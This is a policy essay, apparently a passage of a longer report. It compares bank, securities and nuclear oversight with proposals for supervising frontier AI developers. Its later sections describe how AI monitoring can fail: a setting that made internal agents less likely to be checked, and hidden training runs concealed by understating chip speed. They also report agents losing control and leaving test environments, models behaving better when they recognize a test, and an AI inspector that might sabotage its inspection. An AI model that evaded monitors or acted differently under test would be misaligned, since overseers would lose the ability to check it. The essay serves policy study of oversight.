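| Measure | Change in the five states relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments as a share of assets | Up about 3.5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Grew 15% to 21% more |
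| Reported capital as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Core capital as a share of assets | Down about 1 percentage point |

Capital absorbs a lender's losses. The associations made their capital look larger by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the rules allowed. An official who read only the reported capital ratio would have thought these lenders were getting safer.

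They had very little capital to absorb losses. Across the industry, average tangible capital, which excludes items like goodwill, was below 1% of assets. At that average, an association with $100 million in assets would have had less than $1 million in tangible capital. Its extra risky investments would have come to about $7 million by the end of 1985, so losing one-seventh of that money would have used up all its tangible capital.

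The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Kandrac and Schlusche also found it when they compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, where oil mattered little. Similar commercial banks in the five states had different supervisors, and Kandrac and Schlusche found no increase in risky lending at those banks.

In early 1986 other regions lent about 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week effort. Risk-taking stopped increasing relative to other regions, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the loss of supervisors had caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They called this calculation naive because it applies the odds of failure in other regions to these five states.

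This was an extreme case, because supervision almost disappeared just after Congress had let the associations make risky new investments. The study therefore doesn't show what a 10% cut in staff would do. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examined smaller differences in supervision, using more recent data. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention from supervisors than similar banks that rank lower by size in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

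### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, but the bank still failed. Between 2019 and 2021, its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California closed the bank that day. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

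The Federal Reserve reviewed its own work that spring. The table draws on two parts of that review, *Key Takeaways* and *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company).

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in three yearly examinations, but issued no finding |
| May 2021 | Rated management satisfactory |
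| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, and put off that year's rating to gather support for a downgrade |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded management to "less than satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modeled interest rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had not finished a planned downgrade for interest rate risk when the bank failed |

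Supervisors took nine months to go from considering a downgrade of the bank's management rating to issuing one. A new team had taken over in 2021, when the bank became large enough for closer supervision. The team was reluctant to overturn a rating that was only a few months old without further examination. The bank was also still profitable, which made its weak controls look less dangerous.

Supervisors showed the same caution in smaller decisions. From April to December 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer. Supervisors could have cited this as a violation, but waited because the bank was looking to fill the post. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect a formal agreement on its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

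Meanwhile, the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests and changed its assumptions for measuring risk so that the risk looked smaller. It also removed hedges against higher interest rates.

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed. The House Oversight Committee (2023) heard testimony that supervisors had concentrated on compliance processes and minor risks instead of the bank's finances. The findings partly support this criticism, since at least 13 concerned computer systems and data and only one concerned interest rate risk. But six concerned liquidity problems that were central to the bank's failure, including its stress tests and its plans for raising cash in an emergency. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that examiners should have looked more closely at interest rate risk.

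People disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and a policy shift that led staff to believe they needed more evidence before acting. A shortage of staff may also have contributed, since banks' total assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, reached a different conclusion in September 2026. According to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the review found that staff knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, and that neither the looser rules nor instructions from the former head of supervision had caused the delay. It attributed the delay to a long-standing culture in which staff feared acting unless they were certain,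 and to confusion about who could make decisions.

Neither review is entirely independent. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) released a letter arguing that Starling appeared closely connected to Randal Quarles, the former head of supervision who had designed the looser rules. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) also describes Starling's preliminary findings as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. But the two reviews agree on the most useful point, that supervisors had seen serious problems and kept collecting evidence.

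The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports to senior officials on unresolved concerns, which should make it harder for a known problem to stay with one team for a year. Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed is also regrouping its supervisors into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. The higher thresholds look harder to justify, because an earlier increase, from $50 billion to $100 billion, delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

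### How the SEC pays for tips

Filings and examinations both depend heavily on records the company keeps. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has given company insiders, and anyone else with useful evidence, a financial reason to contact the SEC.

A tipster can earn an award by voluntarily providing original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10% to 30% of what the government collects, which may be much less than the sanctions it imposes. Suppose a court orders a company to pay $20 million and the government collects $12 million:

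10% × $12 million = $1.2 million

30% × $12 million = $3.6 million

If the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, as here, the SEC normally presumes that the tipster should get the full 30%. It can pay less if the tipster took part in the fraud, waited too long to report it or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. Awards come from a fund financed by penalties, so they don't reduce what harmed investors receive. Tipsters can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer.

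An SEC rule also bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements was based on this rule. The first case under the rule, in 2015, involved KBR, an engineering company that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC had no evidence that the statement had silenced anyone, but KBR paid $130,000 to settle.

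The penalties later grew. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with clients who had received more than $1,000 to resolve a complaint. The agreements let clients answer questions from the SEC but not contact it first, which would have blocked reports that the SEC could not have known to ask for.

### Do the payments work?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

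| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

The remaining cases came to light in other ways, such as through the company itself or analysts. The study can count only discovered frauds, so these figures may not describe the ones that stayed hidden.

Employees usually know more than outsiders, but many who spoke up suffered for it. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities.

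Money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This is a realistic option in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap is very large, but it doesn't prove that rewards lead more employees to report fraud, because health care differs from other industries in many ways.

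*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a better test. Federal appeals courts interpret the False Claims Act differently, and some of their rulings made it easier for whistleblowers to win money. After such rulings, whistleblowers in the regions those courts cover filed more lawsuits. The government spent longer investigating the lawsuits and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

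Payments may also deter fraud. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that already faced paid whistleblowers with companies for which the SEC program was a bigger change. The first group already faced them because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. Accounting fraud in the second group fell by 12% to 22% relative to the first. Companies could instead have become better at hiding fraud, but this seems less likely because rewards should make hidden fraud easier to detect.

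### The program in numbers

The SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by September 2024. The annual amount varies greatly because a few cases account for much of the money.

| Fiscal year | Awarded | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 |
| 2026, as of August | Over $88 million | 25 |

The first two rows come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the third from Whistleblower Network News. The average award fell from about $5.4 million in 2024 to $1.25 million in 2025. The SEC also rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards depend on cases that started years earlier, so a few bad months don't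 prove that the agency has become stingier, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career may still conclude that it has.

### Weak tips and internal channels

Critics of paid tips worry that rewards will bring regulators too many worthless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent around 12,000 of them. The other 15,000 amount to roughly 310 for each person who received an award that year. This ratio makes the tips look less useful than they are, because a tip can help staff without leading to sanctions above the $1 million needed for an award, and most awards are for tips from earlier years. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

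The results from Dey and colleagues also count against the objection, since larger rewards brought more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them. But a lawsuit usually requires a lawyer, who has little reason to take a hopeless case. Sending the SEC a tip takes little effort or money, so larger rewards might not have the same effect on tips.

Another objection is that employees will go straight to the government for money when the company could have fixed the problem sooner. To discourage this, the SEC can increase the award for someone who used the company's internal reporting system. An employee who reports internally also has 120 days to go to the SEC and have the tip dated from the internal report, so a colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime doesn't count as first.

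In fiscal 2021, the SEC reported that more than three-quarters of the award winners who had worked for the company involved had first raised their concerns internally or understood that managers already knew. Award winners aren't typical of everyone who sends a tip, and they had a reason to use internal channels, but the figure suggests that rewards don't usually make people skip internal reporting.

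The law gives employees a stronger reason to report outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Employees who tell only their manager still have some protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they have less time to file a complaint and can't claim the double back pay that Dodd-Frank offers. A cautious lawyer would probably advise them to contact the SEC as well.

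### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. He told clients that he was investing their money in large American companies and using options to limit the risk. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, had been warning the SEC since 2000. His employer had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns, and he concluded that nobody could earn them honestly. In 2005 he sent the SEC a long memo titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". He pointed out that one fund that invested with Madoff had reported only seven losing months in 14 and a half years, or 4% of the total:

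7 ÷ 174 months = 4%

A strategy based on ordinary shares should have lost money far more often. Markopolos also calculated that Madoff would have needed more of a certain kind of option than existed on the exchange.

*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, found that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. None of the staff involved had checked with an independent third party whether Madoff was making the trades he claimed.

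Two SEC offices had examined Madoff at about the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of the teams. Staff who investigated Markopolos's memo discounted him because he was neither a Madoff employee nor an investor, and one recalled hearing that he wanted a reward. They caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. In 2006 Madoff gave them the number of his account at the central depository that holds American shares and expected them to discover the fraud within days, but they never obtained the records that would have exposed him. After he confessed, the SEC needed only a few days and a phone call to the depository to confirm that the trades were fake.

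At the time, the SEC could pay only for tips about insider trading, and in 20 years it had paid a total of less than $160,000 to five people. The scandal helped persuade Congress to create the much larger program of 2010. But Markopolos had come forward without a reward, and his information was good enough to act on. In 2011 the SEC started putting all tips into one database, so that each office can see what the others have received. It also tightened its rules for investment advisers who control their clients' money. Many of these advisers now get a surprise visit each year from an independent accountant, who checks that the assets exist.

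## Which parts of the older regimes could work for AI

Most AI laws have copied the older regimes' duty to report bad news, but few have copied the features that let someone check a company's reports. The table compares six features. Its nuclear, chemical and financial columns cover the programs described earlier, and "partly" means the feature is weak or incomplete.

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemicals | Finance | US federal AI policy | California, and New York from 2027 | Illinois from 2027 | EU |
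|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Second record that checks the company's own | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Officials on site | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Duty to report bad news | Yes | Yes | Yes | No general duty | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Auditors independent of the company | Yes, government inspectors | Only in the Gujarat trial | Partly | No | No | Partly, from 2028 | Partly |
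| Rewards for tips | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The state and EU laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover, but officials don't get a running account of how much compute a company uses. EU officials can demand access to a model and the systems around it, but none are permanently stationed at a lab.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

AI chips resemble the solid fuel assemblies at a reactor, because inspectors can count them exactly. Few companies design the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A government could make each seller report the serial numbers it ships and each buyer confirm what arrived, as the waste manifest does for drums. Inspectors could then check a sample. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a cluster had gone missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including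 at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

These records show where the chips are, but not what they are being used for. A developer that rents chips leaves a second record with the cloud company, which bills it by the number of chips and hours. These bills are so large that they would be hard to hide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, much of it committed for years ahead.

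The 2023 federal order would have made cloud companies report some foreign customers, and a similar rule could make them report American developers. Such a rule would reveal little about Google, which trains on its own machines. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in developers that rent from them, so their records are less independent of those developers than a waste plant's records are of its customers.

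Researchers have proposed a way to find undeclared training runs, called compute accounting. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, an inspector estimates all the computation that a company's chips performed and checks how much of it the declared uses explain:

unexplained chip time = total chip time − chip time needed for declared work

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Its declared training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 208 million chip-hours if the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. The unexplained remainder is less than 4% of the total, but it is enough to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. Plutonium plants have the same problem, since a small percentage of a large total can matter.

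Larkfield could also understate how fast its chips work. Suppose it declared a smaller run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and claimed that its chips achieved only 30% of their theoretical speed. The run would seem to take nearly all the available time. If the chips really achieved 40%, about a quarter of the time would be left over, enough to train a secret model with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Even an honest company may declare less computation than its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An inspector who had only those two numbers couldn't tell the repeated work from a hidden run half the size of the declared one.

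One remedy is for an inspector to rerun part of the training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on trusted chips, and compare the result and the time it took with the original run. This would require the company's data and model weights, so it would have to be done somewhere very secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium.

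Even perfect accounting covers only the clusters that inspectors know about. Iraq hid its nuclear program by leaving it out of the accounts, and a developer could do the same with a data center. A register of chip sales would help, because inspectors could ask where any chips missing from the accounts went.

### How computation differs from plutonium

Eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous whoever holds them, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP might produce a model that can help design a pathogen, a harmless model, or a failed model that the developer deletes. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to refine any definition based on computation as they learned which training runs produced dangerous abilities.

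The amount of computation that matters also shrinks over time, whereas the IAEA's guideline for plutonium has stayed at 8 kg since the 1970s. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, in three years a developer will be able to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the EU's current threshold.

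The most serious difference between plutonium and model weights is probably that weights can be copied. If someone steals plutonium, less of it remains, and sufficiently accurate accounting would show the loss. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so every chip-hour is still accounted for. Computing records are therefore most useful before and during training. To find out who has a copy afterwards, a regulator would need network logs and reports of security breaches.

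*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposed approving AI models much as aviation officials certify aircraft, listed the weakness of compute thresholds as one of its five major challenges. It still called for urgent research on tracking how developers use computation. This seems right, because a regulator with good chip records would know, without asking developers, who can train a frontier model.

### Evaluators and inspectors inside the labs

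Outsiders have begun working inside AI companies by invitation. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent evaluators or auditors, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord leaves the companies to police themselves, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) pointed out.

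Two proposals would put such access into law. California's Assembly Bill 1 would have the state assign evaluators to large developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation.

The best argument for putting evaluators inside a lab is that some faults exist only in its internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found during its three-week trial at Anthropic. Changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify the activity of its internal agents, so its monitoring system was much less likely to check them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outside tester with only a copy of the model could not have found it.

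Banking offers some support for this argument. *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026) summarized research showing that examiners' ratings reflect public data but also contain nonpublic information, and that they are more informative when examiners work on site.

Companies worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. An evaluator might overhear a conversation about an unrelated project and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that testing on site can be safer than testing remotely, which may require a company to send access credentials over the internet. They suggest company computers, locked rooms, and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some of a company's own engineers could join a competitor without any waiting period, so an evaluator might be the smaller risk. Countries have managed greater risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues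 note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and tell human inspectors only about possible violations. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure the system saw all the code and nobody could trick it. The system might also try to sabotage the inspection.

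Capture is harder to prevent. Inspectors who spend years in a company's offices may come to see its problems as the staff do, or hope to work there. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes this risk as especially serious where companies can pay much more than the government, and few industries pay as well as AI. Regulators could move inspectors between companies, as the NRC does between plants, and examine several labs on the same subject at once, as the Federal Reserve does with banks. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so an inspector who offends one of them may lose access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field.

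There are also too few people who can do the work. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not query the model involved. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than 13 times the annual budget CNN reported for the federal testing center. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which could make it reluctant to publish bad news about a major supplier.

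One way to pay for expertise is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, works under the SEC's supervision, as Lawfare described. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body that would use industry money to pay market wages. Every member company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The paper acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. The point about lobbying is fair, but it is a poor reason to give each company a vote on its own inspectors.

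Voluntary access also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues point out that courts can demand what an evaluator has written, as when a judge ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by refusing them access. The best solution is probably to make access compulsory for every large developer.

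### Should inspectors be able to stop a test?

Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity or limit its growth, while evaluators at AI labs can only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor who studies bank supervision, called this a fundamental difference in a CNBC interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Hill thought evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if the company could choose them, control what they saw and ignore their conclusions. Hill also warned that continuous supervision is expensive and may favor large companies over small competitors.

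Wills proposed a stronger version, in which the law would bar companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accepted supervision. Government supervisors could attend meetings, interview staff, delay a release and, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills acknowledged that officials with so much discretion could act arbitrarily or block useful innovations.

Regulators with strong powers don't always use them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have intervened but spent months gathering evidence instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require each company and its supervisor to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system, because an untested power may not work.

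A limited power might be a reasonable start, such as letting an inspector pause a test for three days and requiring a senior official to decide whether to extend the pause. If OpenAI had hosted such an inspector on July 5, 2026, a pause after the takeover of its internal software service would have lasted until July 8, a day after the hacking tests actually resumed. The senior official would still have had to extend the pause to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

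### Auditors and bad news

Regulators could copy parts of the Gujarat trial fairly easily. From 2027, New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its system, and a state could pay auditors from a similar fund. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but they can't choose their inspectors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because if only two firms were qualified, each developer would soon know both well.

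Gujarat's surprise rechecks worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. An AI audit likewise needs tests that another team can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding. Until those standards exist, two honest auditors could run different tests and reach different conclusions.

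The duty to report bad news should cover evidence of risk as well as actual harm. Most of California's categories require somebody to be hurt, while American chemical law requires companies to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that there is a substantial risk. A similar rule for AI could have covered the July 5 takeover. Companies would still argue about what counts as substantial, as DuPont did over PFOA, so the law should also list events that they must always report, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

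The EU's rules show why a list would help. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the reporting duty should cover cybersecurity breaches because the duty's purpose is to give officials information that companies hold. The argument is good, but a company could choose not to report a breach and bet that a court will disagree with it.

Regulators could also offer an amnesty for old incidents, like the one that brought EPA more than 10,000 documents. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, as California alleges, companies might well report many incidents under an AI amnesty.

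### Cash for AI whistleblowers

In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report illegal exports of AI chips. This is a relatively easy case for rewards, because investigators can look for the chips and check whether the seller had a license. Rewards for tips about dangerous models would be harder to design.

Whistleblower rewards could compensate employees for money they lose by reporting. An engineer with $2 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if a report cut the share price by 10%, even if nobody retaliated, and legal protection doesn't cover that loss. Larger rewards also brought more whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act. AI companies hold information that very few outsiders could discover, so one good tip might be very valuable to a regulator.

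Most AI fines are too small to finance rewards on the SEC's model, which pays 10% to 30% of the money collected:

| Law | Maximum fine for a company with 2 billion in revenue | 30% of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | €60 million | €18 million |

The Californian award would be little more than half a year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer. Under the SEC's rules there would be no award, because sanctions must exceed $1 million. A tester who warned about a lawful but reckless release would also get nothing, because there would be no fine. A government could instead pay fixed awards from a fund, but officials would have to decide how much a warning was worth without a court judgment to guide them.

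Rewards could also do harm. An employee might copy secret documents or even model weights to support a claim, which would create a new security risk. Colleagues might stop writing frank reports about small problems if they thought someone could use them to claim a reward. Safety staff are a harder case because finding dangers is their job. The SEC generally makes compliance and internal audit staff wait 120 days after reporting inside the company before they can claim an award. At an AI company, such a rule would apply to the people most likely to understand the danger, and 120 days is longer than Larkfield's whole training run.

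It would therefore make sense to limit rewards at first to violations that investigators can verify, such as a false safety statement, a hidden training run or an unreported theft of weights. Employees who warn about dangers that break no law need protection more urgently than payment, and most staff at Californian labs don't yet clearly have that protection.

### No agreed measure of danger

Regulators can measure a factory's chemical releases by weight and a bank's capital in dollars, although people argue about the limits. Tarullo (2026) notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that people still disagree about whether capital and liquidity rules should have been stricter before the bank failures of 2023, but both sides of that dispute can use the same balance sheet.

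AI has no equivalent measure of a model's tendency to deceive people or resist control. Testers can often measure whether a model is able to do something dangerous, such as exploit a software flaw, but they have a much harder time measuring whether it would do so unprompted in a situation nobody has tried. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW, told CNBC that serious risks may appear only under combinations of conditions that evaluators never trigger. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, a problem that doesn't arise when engineers test river water.

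AI models also change more than most things regulators inspect. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) compares banks' earlier scorecards with the AI models they now rent. A scorecard was usually a short list of factors with fixed weights, and supervisors could trace each factor to the bank's documents and judge whether it made sense. The rented models change continually, so an inspection may describe a version that the bank no longer uses.

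More access alone doesn't solve this problem. METR's staff had employee-level access when they assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain. Yet the speed of research should be easier to measure than a model's intentions. Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic, and include alignment among the areas that evaluators could usefully assess in the near term. They may be right that evaluators would find particular failures, but finding those is far from producing a score that a regulator could write into law.

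The older measures were also less solid than they look. Silicon Valley Bank's reported equity excluded a loss of about $15 billion, and the toxics inventory adds up chemicals by weight even though their toxicity differs enormously. Regulators used these numbers anyway and improved some of them later. The lack of a perfect measure is therefore a weak reason to postpone inspections of AI companies. But because the measures are imperfect, regulators have strong reason not to let a company treat a passed test as proof that its model is safe.

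In the meantime, inspectors can check many facts without measuring how dangerous a model is. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long they take to build a system, how long they take to check it, and how many decisions they changed after someone objected. An inspector at Larkfield could also find out why a manager had called the missing activity log an ordinary software bug.
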